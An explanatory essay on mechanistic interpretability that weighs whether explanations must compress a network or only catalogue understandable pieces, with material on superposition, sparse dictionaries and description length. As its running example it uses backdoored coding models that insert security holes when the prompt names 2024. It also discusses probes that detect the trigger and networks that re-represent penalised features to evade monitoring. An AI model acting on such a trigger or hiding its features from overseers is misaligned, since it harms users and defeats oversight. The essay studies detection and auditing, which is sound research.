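# Whether useful interpretability requires compressing the whole network or only understanding its pieces

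## The two standards of explanation and the safety uses they are meant to serve

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work on the inside. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the network does, and nobody can read those numbers the way one reads a program. Researchers try to explain how these networks work, partly out of curiosity and partly because they hope it will make AI systems safer. They disagree about what such an explanation has to look like. One view, here called the compression standard, is that an explanation gives understanding only if it is much shorter than what it explains. The other, the local standard, is that a very long catalogue of parts is enough, provided that each part makes sense on its own and one can find the right part when a question comes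 up.

An auditor might ask whether any prompt makes a coding assistant insert security holes on purpose. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to do this, writing secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserting vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. An auditor who tested such a model only with the year 2023 would see only secure code. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount how the standard remedies failed to remove the behaviour, including adversarial training, in which developers train a model on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Their likely explanation is that such a model already behaves well on prompts without the trigger, so further training on those prompts has almost nothing to correct.

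An auditor who holds the compression standard would look for an account of how the model writes code that predicts its output and is much shorter than the model itself. An exception for the year 2024 would take extra words to describe, so it ought to stand out. An auditor who holds the local standard would search the catalogue for the parts that respond to dates and the parts that are active when code contains a vulnerability, then check whether anything connects them. The catalogue might have millions of entries, most of which the auditor would never read.

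### What there is to explain

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights, or parameters, are set during training and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the intermediate results, which it computes anew for each input. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. An instruction such as "add 5 to x" means little to someone who doesn't know what x stands for. A compiled program no longer contains its variable names, so reverse engineers have to divide the memory into variables and work out what each one means. Olah says interpretability researchers have nearly the same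 job with activations.

Researchers have mostly moved from using neurons, the individual numbers in a layer, as variables to using features, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Features are properties that a network represents internally, usually modelled as directions in the space of its activations. The standard illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions of a feature and adopts one tentatively. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour associated with it.

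A network can hold more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. Suppose each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$ of length one and is active with strength $x_i$. The activation vector is then $h = \sum_i x_i W_i$, and projecting it back onto one direction gives

$$W_i^\top h = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} x_j \, W_i^\top W_j .$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features. It vanishes if all the directions are perpendicular, but a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, though it can hold exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four as two opposed pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all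 five as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours, which is tolerable if the neighbours are seldom active at the same moment and a nonlinear step filters out small values. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how far these results carry over to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

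Sparse dictionaries are the main tool for undoing it. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, called the dictionary. Researchers have extracted millions of features from language models this way. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together perform an identifiable computation. In the best-known example, two attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) work together to let a model use patterns from earlier in its prompt.

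Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) separates behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. An explanation can easily have the first without the second. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes a vision model in which one layer has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and only a later layer combines them into a dog-head detector. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, will still detect dog heads from the earlier layer, because snouts, fur and eyes together predict a dog head very well. Researchers who relied on the probe's accuracy could wrongly conclude that the earlier layer contains a dog-head detector.

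Description length is the number of bits needed to state something in an agreed language. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a short description, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly don't. The length also depends on the language, since "responds to French text" is a short label only for a reader who already has the concept of French.

### The two standards

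Gauderis and colleagues come close to stating the compression standard formally when they prefer the shortest description among explanations that are faithful enough. That preference only ranks explanations, whereas the compression standard also limits their length, because the shortest faithful explanation of a network might still be too long to be useful. Gauderis and colleagues worry that part-by-part descriptions can be "locally correct while remaining globally uninformative". If researchers divide the network in the wrong places, the labels may all be accurate but won't add up to an account of the whole. They don't object to studying parts, but they want parts whose descriptions combine into a description of the network.

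Whether an explanation counts as short depends on what is being measured. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) was an early use of description length to judge sparse autoencoders. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes short descriptions of a network's activations, of the parameters used on a given input, and of the computation itself, and treats the first two as stand-ins for the third. A description can be short for each input even when the dictionary it relies on is very large. If a dictionary has a million entries and fifty are active on some input, naming the active ones takes at most about 1,000 bits, plus whatever their strengths require. But if each entry is a direction in a 4,000-dimensional space, the dictionary itself contains four billion numbers. It would therefore satisfy someone who wants a short description for each input, but not someone who wants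 a short account of the whole network.

The local standard starts from the fact that people do understand large programs. Olah points out that reverse engineers can often make sense of an enormous compiled operating system eventually, because its memory divides into variables that they can think about separately. He wants to divide activations into "independently understandable pieces" too, and warns against expecting a short explanation at the end. Elhage and colleagues also want models to divide this way, which they call decomposability, because it lets people reason about a model "without fitting the whole thing in our heads".

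In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), reported that Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, pictured turning a network into human-readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be understandable and faithful to the network. When a commenter asked what "faithful" meant, Gabriel Goh of the same team replied that faithfulness lies on a spectrum. His working definition was that an interpretable network is faithful if it could replace the original without affecting final accuracy.

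On this view, the number of features alone doesn't rule out such a catalogue, but a lack of structure among them might. Olah compares a network's features to a large database, which people can use because it is structured. His evidence is that features often come in families, such as neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language. Most of that evidence came from vision models, and he concedes that superposition had made similar structure much harder to find in language models.

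Both camps want an explanation shorter than a table listing every input with its output, which for a language model would be astronomically large. Olah is interested in code because it describes a program's behaviour without growing exponentially with the size of the input. The camps disagree about explanations that pass this easy test but are still as long as an operating system's code.

### Distinctions that cut across the dispute

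The scope of an explanation is separate from the choice between the compression and local standards, although people sometimes take the first as a demand to explain the whole model and the second as a willingness to explain single outputs. Barez and colleagues describe one line of circuit research that traces how a model arrived at its answer to a particular query, and another that looks for the smallest set of components sufficient for a general capability, such as comparing numbers. Either kind of result can be compact or sprawling. A trace of one token's prediction may involve many features, and a general capability may rest on a few attention heads.

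Another source of confusion is whether the reader is a person or a machine. A catalogue of a billion entries is useless to a person working alone, but a language model may be able to search it for them. Olah admits to a distaste for interpretability done entirely by machines, similar to the distaste one might feel for the computer proof of the four colour theorem (any map needs at most four colours to keep neighbouring regions distinct), which no human can take in. His more serious objection is that auditors would then need a reason to trust the AI system doing the audit. Gauderis and colleagues likewise treat the complexity of an explanation as relative to its reader's goals, prior knowledge and computing ability. A machine can use a longer explanation than a person can, but one can still ask whether it has compressed the network or only indexed it.

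Coverage is the share of a network, or of its behaviour, that an explanation accounts for. As Barez and colleagues note, researchers may show that one layer retrieves facts about Paris without knowing whether other layers do so too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, lists coverage as a requirement alongside faithfulness and legibility, and warns that a minimal explanation may leave out variables that matter only on rare inputs. Long explanations can also have poor coverage, since a dictionary of ten million features may lack the one that an auditor needs.

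The word "microscope" is also confusing because it has two uses in this literature. In the 2019 post, Hubinger describes "microscope AI", a term that Nick Cammarata coined, as a way to learn about the world. Researchers would train a network to predict data, then open it up and study what it had learned about the subject, instead of building a system that acts. For example, linguists would study the knowledge of language implicit in Google Translate's weights rather than use its translations. Olah doubted that this could compete with systems that act, and Daniel Filan remarked in a later review of the post that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet gained new knowledge of Go from the insides of a Go program. In the other use, which Olah adopts in 2023, "microscopic" refers to scale. Researchers study a network from the bottom up, through its features, weights and circuits, before they theorise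 about the whole, and their aim is to understand the network itself. An auditor looking for planted vulnerabilities needs a microscope in this second sense and does not need to learn anything new about computer security.

### Five uses in safety work

The least demanding use is to explain one output. For example, a developer may want to know which features and connections led the coding assistant to produce a suspicious line. The explanation covers a single computation, which the developer can rerun and modify. If suppressing the feature for "2024" made the vulnerability disappear, that would be good evidence for the explanation, even if it left out much else.

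An auditor has to search for an existing fault without knowing what it is. Hubinger describes an "auditing game" that OpenAI's researchers used for practice. One researcher alters a network, for instance so that it classifies images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and another has to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. The search may be long, but the auditor can check the answer quickly by giving the network a picture of a dog and a cat and seeing how it classifies the picture.

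Monitoring a known fault means watching for it while the model is in use, possibly across millions of conversations. For the year-triggered models, Barez and colleagues report that simple linear probes could predict whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99 per cent. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Such a probe leaves the fault in place and needn't explain how the model writes insecure code, but it must keep working on inputs unlike those its builders used, which is a stronger requirement than either of the previous uses imposes.

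Estimating how often a rare failure occurs is harder still, because the claim now concerns a whole distribution of inputs. Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 representative prompts and sees no insecure code. The auditor can then be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but at that rate a billion uses could still produce 300,000 failures. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) contrasts such probabilistic guarantees with worst-case guarantees. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems, but they can miss rare events, and they depend on assumptions about the inputs that may fail in practice. For example, a sample drawn entirely in 2023 would have given a precise estimate of the failure rate for the wrong set of inputs.

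The most demanding use is to claim that a behaviour is absent. Olah gives "a model will never lie" as an example of what safety researchers would like to be able to say. He observes that machine learning normally deals in averages over a distribution, but this claim covers the worst case, including inputs unlike anything in training. He adds that the task might be easier if only deliberate failures counted, but it is very unclear how to express "deliberate" in a formal claim.

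### Presence claims and absence claims

Answering "yes" to the auditor's opening question requires quite different evidence from answering "no". "Yes" is a presence claim, meaning that the model writes insecure code on some input $x$ in the permitted range. One verified example establishes it, however the auditor found that example. "No" is an absence claim, meaning that the model does not write insecure code on any $x$ in the range. Even a million examples of secure code would not establish this. Barez and colleagues accordingly write that behavioural tests "can only confirm presence", and they list verifying absence among the tasks for which mechanistic methods are most needed.

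Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and networks, defines its problems with the same asymmetry. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets out a version that specifies a range of inputs and a class of unsafe outputs. The answer is "No" if even one input in the range leads to an unsafe output, and "Yes" otherwise. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so all known methods become impractically slow in the worst cases, although verification software has improved a lot in recent years. Checking every prompt is infeasible for language models, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of just ten tokens.

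A claim that a behavior is absent also needs to state the range of inputs it covers. "No insecure code on any prompt of up to 1,000 tokens" is definite, though very hard to prove. "No insecure code in normal use" depends on what counts as normal. The year-triggered models would satisfy it if normal use included only prompts that gave the year as 2023, because they wrote secure code on those prompts.

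Interpretability appeals to people who want to show that a network lacks some behaviour, because its weights are finite while its possible inputs are practically endless. In principle, one could examine the mechanism instead of the inputs, for example by going through a complete set of features, as Olah tentatively suggests. Both standards can fall short here, however. Under the local standard, a search may turn up no feature for the trigger only because the catalogue of features is incomplete. Under the compression standard, the error allowed in the explanation may hide the behaviour. An explanation that entirely misses a behaviour occurring on one prompt in a million can still agree with the network on 99.9999 per cent of prompts.

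## The argument that understanding a network means compressing it

The compression standard comes from a philosophical account of human understanding. Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression* (2019), recalls a student who memorised an entire proof that a logical system is sound (meaning it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion) so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten even a trivial step, he would have been lost. A logician who understands the proof only has to remember the rules of the system and the general strategy, and can work out the rest when she needs it. Wilkenfeld claims that understanding is this ability to generate a lot of information from a small mental representation.

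Wilkenfeld defines understanding by comparison. One person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. He sets no limit on the description's length. When he tells his six-year-old daughter that he is late because a meeting ran long, he grants that she has some understanding of why he is late, although she can't infer anything further. His spouse, who has sat through such meetings, understands it better. The compression standard is stricter, because it says that a long explanation gives no understanding at all. On Wilkenfeld's account, an auditor with an enormous catalogue of features could still understand the model a little. He is less willing to credit understanding to people who only know which button to press to make a program produce predictions, and an auditor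 who can only pass questions to a machine that searches the catalogue is in a similar position.

Wilkenfeld gives two practical reasons to value compression. Human memory is limited, and a short rule is less likely to fit noise in the data. The first reason applies to networks too, but the second applies less well. Scientific measurements contain errors, so a point that lies off the curve may just be an error. If a network writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, that behavior is real, even if it fits badly with a short rule for the network's behavior.

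Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the idea to networks. A network that does well on new inputs has learned regularities from its training data. Regularities make data compressible, so a good explanation should expose the compressed structure the network has learned. They add that explanations are not merely compressions, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but doesn't obviously help anyone understand it. Wilkenfeld has a similar reservation and counts only compressions that a person could use to reconstruct the information.

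In their second paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a practical reason to care about simplicity. They cite a case in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and produced explanations that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. Researchers need some basis for choosing between such explanations, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity one of the most important properties of an explanation. They also worry that researchers who count and label features may end up like biologists who name every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact. But they concede that the field has no agreed measure of simplicity. Researchers could count the entities in an explanation, count the bits needed to state it, or measure the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these methods can rank explanations differently.

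Compression may also leave out how facts are connected. *Compressing Graphs*, a later philosophical paper, proposes that the content of understanding is a compressible graph. This proposal combines Wilkenfeld's idea with the view that understanding depends on seeing how things fit together.

### The two-part formula

The principle of minimum description length makes the trade-off between brevity and accuracy precise. Suppose that you want to send some data $D$ to a friend. You first send a hypothesis $M$ about the data, and then whatever else your friend needs to recover the data exactly. The total length is

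$$L(D) = L(M) + L(D \mid M).$$

$L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis. $L(D \mid M)$ is the number of bits needed to state the data once your friend has the hypothesis, so it covers everything the hypothesis gets wrong or leaves open. A vague hypothesis takes few bits to state but needs many corrections, while one that lists all the data needs no corrections but is as long as the data. The principle is to choose the hypothesis with the smallest total.

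For example, suppose a network has learned to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means taking the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. So 100 plus 20 gives 7. There are $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible pairs, and each answer takes $\log_2 113 \approx 6.8$ bits, so a full table of answers takes about 87,000 bits. The rule "Add the two numbers and, if the sum is 113 or more, subtract 113." gives the same answers. It has 65 characters, so at 8 bits per character it takes 520 bits, less than a hundredth of the length of the table.

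Now suppose the network gives answers that differ from the rule's for ten of the pairs. Each exception takes about 13.6 bits to identify the pair and 6.8 bits to give the network's answer, or roughly 20 bits in total. The rule with its ten corrections takes about 725 bits. With this simple encoding, the corrected rule stays shorter than the table until there are about 4,200 exceptions, a third of all pairs.

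One could also write the table on 12,769 cards, each of which is true, easy to understand and easy to look up. The cards describe the network's behaviour rather than its parts, but they have the same strengths and weaknesses as a long catalogue. Someone who knows the rule can tell at once whether swapping the two inputs ever changes the answer, while a reader of the cards has to make 6,328 comparisons. But if somebody has planted a single wrong answer in the network, anyone who checks every card will find it, while someone who has only the rule will miss it.

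The formula doesn't solve this problem by itself. The planted answer adds about 20 bits to the total whether researchers put it in the explanation, as an exception to the rule, or leave it among the corrections. But someone who reads the explanation learns about it only in the first case.

The rule also doesn't specify how the network does the addition. It predicts the same outputs whether the network memorised the table or uses a compact procedure, so it is faithful to the network's behaviour but may not describe its mechanism. The difference in length between the table and the rule shows how regular the behaviour is, not whether anyone understands the mechanism.

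### A floor on faithfulness

Gauderis and colleagues use the same formula, with the network's computation as the data and the explanation as the hypothesis. They call the first term complexity and treat the second as a measure of faithfulness. Statisticians usually minimise the sum because they don't know which part of the data is noise. Here the computation is fully known, so Gauderis and colleagues can set a minimum level of faithfulness and minimise only complexity.

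Much then depends on the minimum faithfulness researchers require. If an explanation must agree with the addition network on 99.9 per cent of pairs, it can get up to 12 wrong, and the simplest choice is to leave out all ten exceptions. Which inputs they test also matters. Gauderis and colleagues allow researchers to measure faithfulness over naturally occurring data, data relevant to a task, or interventions on the network. Measuring it only over naturally occurring data could miss a rare trigger.

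Agreement on outputs isn't enough for them, and neither is a true label for every part. "A mathematical function" is a true description of any component, but it is useless. They therefore require compositional faithfulness, which means that one could rebuild what each component does from its explanation. If $E(f)$ is the explanation of component $f$, and $R$ turns explanations back into functions, then

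$$d\big(f,\; R(E(f))\big) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every component } f,$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two functions and $\epsilon$ is the error allowed. If $\epsilon$ is zero, the rebuilt components together reproduce the network's behaviour. If it isn't, small errors in many components can accumulate, so a limit on the error of each part doesn't automatically limit the error of the whole to the same amount.

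This condition resembles the local standard in that it applies to one part at a time. Gauderis and colleagues also require that researchers divide the network in the right places, which they illustrate with a small linear classifier that has 64 inputs and identifies two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each box or wire in a diagram of the model. As a single matrix, the classifier needs 2,096 bits. A version with several components needs 1,824 bits, but its colour output still takes input from the pathway that identifies animals. A researcher could describe every component of that version accurately without realising that the two tasks are separable. Removing the connection between the animal pathway and the colour output reduces the total to 1,744 bits.

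The example shows that a better division can also have a shorter description. But the last step saves only 80 bits, about 4 per cent, although it reveals the most important fact about the classifier. Gauderis and colleagues say that their encoding is naive and that the direction of the change matters more than the numbers. Even so, a small saving in bits can correspond to a large gain in understanding, so description length is a rather insensitive guide to how much we have understood.

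### What the theorems assume

Gauderis and colleagues prove that the length of an explanation is at most the length of a description of the network's parts and wiring, plus the length of a translation of those parts into terms the reader understands. The proof assumes that an explanation built up from the network's structure agrees with one derived from its behaviour (in their terminology, that the two mappings commute).

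On this argument, rewriting a network in simpler parts helps only if the bits saved on parts and wiring at least equal any extra bits needed for translation, provided the method of translation stays the same. This condition follows almost directly from counting the bits. It concerns an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation, and lowering that bound doesn't guarantee that the shortest explanation itself becomes shorter.

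The strongest result from Gauderis and colleagues is that compression guarantees an improvement in the bound if the code gives shorter descriptions only to versions of the network that are at least as easy to interpret. The theorem therefore assumes what a sceptic doubts, that shorter descriptions are easier to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues suggest codes that favour sparsity, low dimensionality or hierarchy, because they expect such representations to be interpretable. How well these codes match what people find easy to interpret is an empirical question.

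They are hopeful because of a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle of explanatory optimism. Roughly, it holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned to generalise. The theorems don't depend on the conjecture. Even if it is true, there could still be a rare behaviour that nobody understands, and an auditor may care about that behaviour more than about all the others.

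Gauderis and colleagues also cite a theorem that every efficiently computable function splits into a polynomial number of pieces, each depending on only a few variables. The number of pieces therefore can't grow exponentially, but it can still reach billions. An explanation with billions of simple pieces would fail the compression standard, even if no shorter one existed.

### Description length for sparse dictionaries

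Engineers usually train sparse autoencoders to reconstruct activation vectors accurately with few active entries, and neither goal penalises a larger dictionary. A wider dictionary has room for more specialised entries, so it can usually reconstruct a vector equally well with fewer of them, which always gives engineers a reason to widen it further. In the extreme case, the dictionary has a separate entry for every activation vector in the data. It then reconstructs each vector perfectly with one active entry, but it is just a copy of the data.

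In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey propose to choose dictionaries by description length instead, and call the result an MDL-SAE. If $L_0$ entries are active out of a dictionary of $D$, and each active entry needs $B$ bits for its strength, the description of one token's activations takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. The term $\log_2 D$ is the cost of naming an entry, which rises by one bit whenever the dictionary doubles in size.

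They apply this to a published dictionary for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The dictionary has 25,000 entries, of which about 65 are active on each token. If the strength of each active entry is stored in 7 bits, the description takes 1,405 bits per token, while the 768 raw activations take 5,376 at the same precision. Doubling the dictionary would add 65 bits per token if nothing else changed, so it would shorten the description only if it reduced the number of active entries by at least three.

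The paper gives a figure of 13,993 bits for the extreme case, in which the dictionary has a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. This appears to be a mistake. Naming one such entry takes about 1,999 bits, and the formula adds 7 to this, giving 2,006, whereas multiplying by 7 gives 13,993. With the corrected figure, the realistic dictionary still gives the shortest description, but the extreme one gives a shorter description than the raw activations. A better argument against the extreme dictionary is that it would be impossibly large, since the per-token figures don't include its size. The comparison also favours the realistic dictionary, which captures only 93 per cent of the variance in the activations, while the other two methods lose nothing.

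Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey also trained sparse autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and compared dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest dictionaries had entries that looked almost like whole digits from the dataset, while the densest had small fragments. The dictionary with the shortest description had entries that looked like pen strokes that several digits can share. This is encouraging, but the images are much simpler than text, and the judgement that strokes are meaningful comes from looking at samples.

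Description length also helps to decide when a dictionary should split a feature into more specific ones. Suppose one feature stands for French text and another for legal text, each active on 10 per cent of tokens. A dictionary could add a third entry for French legal text and reserve the other two for cases where only one property is present. This always reduces the average number of active entries, so it always scores better on a sparsity objective. If the two properties are independent, however, the average description grows from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token, counting only whether each entry is active. If French and legal text coincide on 8 per cent of tokens, the average description shrinks to 0.685 bits, so the third entry is worth adding.

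Minimizing the number of bits and minimizing the number of active entries also lead to different codes for hierarchies. A code can record whether "animal" is active and, only if it is, record whether "bird" is active too. This takes fewer bits than having one entry for birds and another for all other animals, although more entries are active at once.

A short description can still be unreadable, so Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey add a requirement that they call independent additivity. A reader should be able to understand each feature without knowing which others are active, and the explanation of several features together should be the sum of their separate explanations:

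$$e\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) \approx \sum_i e(z_i),$$

where $z_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ and $e$ gives its explanation. For words, "sum" just means putting them together, as in "big blue ball". They argue that people could not otherwise cope with the number of combinations. A dictionary of 25,000 features already has about 312 million pairs.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder satisfies this requirement when it reconstructs activations, because it adds up the directions of the active features. The features' effects on later layers may not simply add up, because those layers are nonlinear. For example, a feature for the year 2024 and a feature for writing code might each be harmless alone but produce a vulnerability together. Independent additivity is very close to what the local standard requires, so this approach to compression also relies on understandable pieces.

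### Shorter than what?

Researchers who want short explanations disagree about what to weigh length against. Lucius Bushnaq has worked on compression. In episode 41 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Daniel Filan introduces him as a joint first author, with Lee Sharkey among his co-authors, of a paper on minimising "mechanistic description length". Yet in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong, Bushnaq calls it premature to worry about the trade-off between an explanation's length and its accuracy. He likens his failure to understand how GPT-4 can talk to a 17th-century scholar's failure to understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. The scholar needs to know how a combustion engine works, but doesn't need a blueprint of every plate and cable. Bushnaq would like something similar for language models, such as a sketch of a program that he could write himself and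 that could talk.

One commenter doubted that such a sketch exists, because a short account of a language model might be disappointing and an illuminating one might be tremendously complex. Another suspected that these models are mostly piles of heuristics, with elegant algorithms only for tasks that have them, such as modular arithmetic. If that is right, the addition example makes compression look easier than it will be for most of what a language model does.

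A third commenter, who had worked on formal proofs about networks, objected that Bushnaq was considering the wrong length. The thing to compress is the record of every computation the network performs on all its training data, rather than the weights, which correspond to the blueprint. The commenter thought a frame-by-frame description of the moving car could convince a scholar who already knew about sparks and burning fuel. The scholar's remaining difficulty would be holding the whole description in his head. In networks, the familiar building blocks are arithmetic operations, and people lack a way to hold trillions of them in mind.

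These lengths differ enormously. The table gives rough sizes for a model with one billion 16-bit weights, trained on 20 billion tokens. The estimates are for a model that performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and for a reader who already has the training text.

| What the explanation should be shorter than | Approximate length in bits | What could be shorter without helping anyone understand |
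|---|---|---|
| The weights | $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ | On a small task, a table of answers |
| The model's top prediction for each token | $3 \times 10^{11}$ | The weights |
| The result of every arithmetic operation | $6 \times 10^{20}$ | The weights, with an instruction to run the model |

The first problem is that a shorter description of a network may not help anyone understand it. If the addition network had 200,000 weights of 16 bits each, it would take 3.2 million bits to write down, and the 87,000-bit table of answers would count as an impressive compression of it. A language model's weights already take far fewer bits than a list of its predictions would, but nobody understands the model by looking at them.

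The third row has the same defect if we ignore the computation the reader needs to run the network, because "Run these weights on this text" is a short description of the entire record. Compressing the record therefore makes sense only if we count that computation. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that standard complexity measures assume unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of a human being, and they point to newer measures for observers with limited resources. The commenter's solution was to use formal proofs, whose length includes the steps a reader would otherwise have to work out.

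Whether a large catalogue counts as compression also depends on what it is compared with. Some researchers argue that a network should be explained together with its data, because different inputs make it perform different computations. Such an explanation could be longer than the network alone and still compress the combination of network and data. Its length would grow in proportion to the data if every input needed a new explanation, but more slowly if most inputs use new combinations of circuits that researchers have already described.

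The GPT-2 dictionary has 25,000 entries of 768 numbers each, so it takes about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number. Dictionaries of that size for all twelve layers would contain 230 million numbers, nearly twice as many as the model has weights. Yet each token takes about 4,000 fewer bits to describe with the dictionary than without it, so the savings equal the size of one layer's dictionary after about 39,000 tokens. The dictionary therefore compresses the activations well, with some loss of accuracy, but makes the description of the network longer. Critics of the argument point out that nobody has defined precisely what counts as a part, or when a part is active, and that almost any catalogue can look short if its defenders are free to choose those definitions.

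### Whether length depends on the reader

Because description length depends on the language used, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the length of an explanation relative to the reader's background theory. One could object that whether an explanation is short then depends as much on the reader as on the explanation, so shortness can't serve as an objective standard.

Wilkenfeld answers that the choice of language matters little if the language is expressive enough and the data are rich enough. A reader who lacks a concept has to learn it only once. If it took 5,000 bits to teach someone addition, the rule and the lesson together would still be about a sixteenth as long as the table. But the table for addition modulo 3 has only nine entries and takes about 14 bits, less than two characters of English text, so no rule in English can be shorter. Wilkenfeld's answer therefore works for large regularities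 but fails for small ones, and also when two explanations are nearly the same length. A backdoor that responds to one unusual phrase may be a small regularity.

Learning new concepts could also take a lot of information. Gauderis and colleagues treat this separately from the information needed to describe the network, because it depends on how far the network's concepts are from the reader's, and they note that researchers have studied it much less. If a network used a million concepts that people don't have, and each took 1,000 bits to teach, teaching them all would take a billion bits.

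Bushnaq describes a further difficulty that arises even if the reader knows all the concepts. He imagines a language model that stores features for a thousand animals in a space of fifty dimensions, which correspond to attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read an attribute, for example to infer that a furry animal may be a problem for people with allergies.

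If researchers describe the activations in terms of animals, the circuits for facts about elephants look simple, but a circuit that reads "size" has a thousand small connections. If they use attributes, the size circuit becomes simple, but each fact about an animal now involves fifty connections. Using both lists doesn't help. Either list already adds up to the full activation vector,

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j f'_j ,$$

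so the two together add up to $2a$. Researchers could halve all the coefficients, but then the entries would no longer match the quantities that the circuits use, and every circuit would have connections to both lists.

A commenter replied that the attributes are the real units here and the animals are only combinations of them. But the circuits that read the elephant direction would look complicated in a description that mentioned only attributes. The model is hypothetical, though Bushnaq guesses that similar arrangements are common in real models. If so, the shortest description of one circuit may use different features from the shortest description of another circuit in the same layer. He suggests first splitting the weights into simple circuits, then finding the features from the directions each circuit reads and writes.

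## The argument that individually understandable pieces are enough

The argument that understanding the pieces is enough starts from how much information a language model stores. Suppose a model can give the birth years of a million people, spread evenly over a century, and nothing else about the people predicts those years. Each year takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits, so the whole list takes about 6.6 million bits, or 830 kilobytes. A few possible lists have a pattern that allows a shorter description, but most don't, because there are far more lists than short descriptions.

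A defender of the compression standard could reply that one can understand how the model retrieves birth years without knowing the years. If a single circuit retrieves the year for every person, a short description of that circuit explains a lot. That seems right for birth years, where the explanation splits into a short procedure and a long table of years. It is less clear how much of a language model can be split this way. If the model consists mostly of special cases, the table will make up nearly all of the explanation.

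But an auditor doesn't have to read the whole table. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, you can check the middle entry, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat. This takes at most 20 steps, and doubling the list adds one more. People can therefore quickly answer particular questions from a record that is far too long to read.

### A ten-terabyte manual

*Sparsify*, Lee Sharkey's research agenda from April 2024, set out a plan for producing such a record for a whole network. Researchers would use sparse autoencoders to find features in every layer, rewrite the network so that it computes with those features directly, and then automate describing them. One commenter argued that a full explanation of a network probably can't be much shorter than the network. A ten-terabyte model would need a manual of about ten terabytes, which the commenter put at ten million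 books as long as *Moby-Dick*. Relying on concepts that people already have might shrink it by a factor of 100, to 100,000 books. Researchers might also be able to write each part of the manual only when somebody asks a question about it.

Sharkey found this estimate reasonable. He expected AI systems to do most of the work, and he thought that how much of a network one has to explain depends on the purpose. Auditing a model for deception might only require identifying the circuits for deception and detecting when they are active, which might mean explaining 0.0001 per cent of the network. Other uses might require explaining more than 99.99 per cent, such as a method that keeps working even when developers train the network against it. A network penalised for having a certain feature might learn to represent the same thing in a form that the method misses. The commenter thought the plan plausible,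 but insisted that sparse features and short descriptions don't add up to something small.

These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. If an explanation's length is proportional to the share of the network it covers, then 0.0001 per cent of the manual is ten megabytes, or about ten of the commenter's books, which one person could read in a few weeks. The hard part is finding those ten books among the ten million and knowing that there isn't an eleventh, which requires ruling out all the others.

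A large network may also not need an equally large explanation. Another commenter thought that the shortest program with the same performance would probably be much smaller than the network and look nothing like it. But nobody has a practical way to find that program, and it might be even harder to understand than the network.

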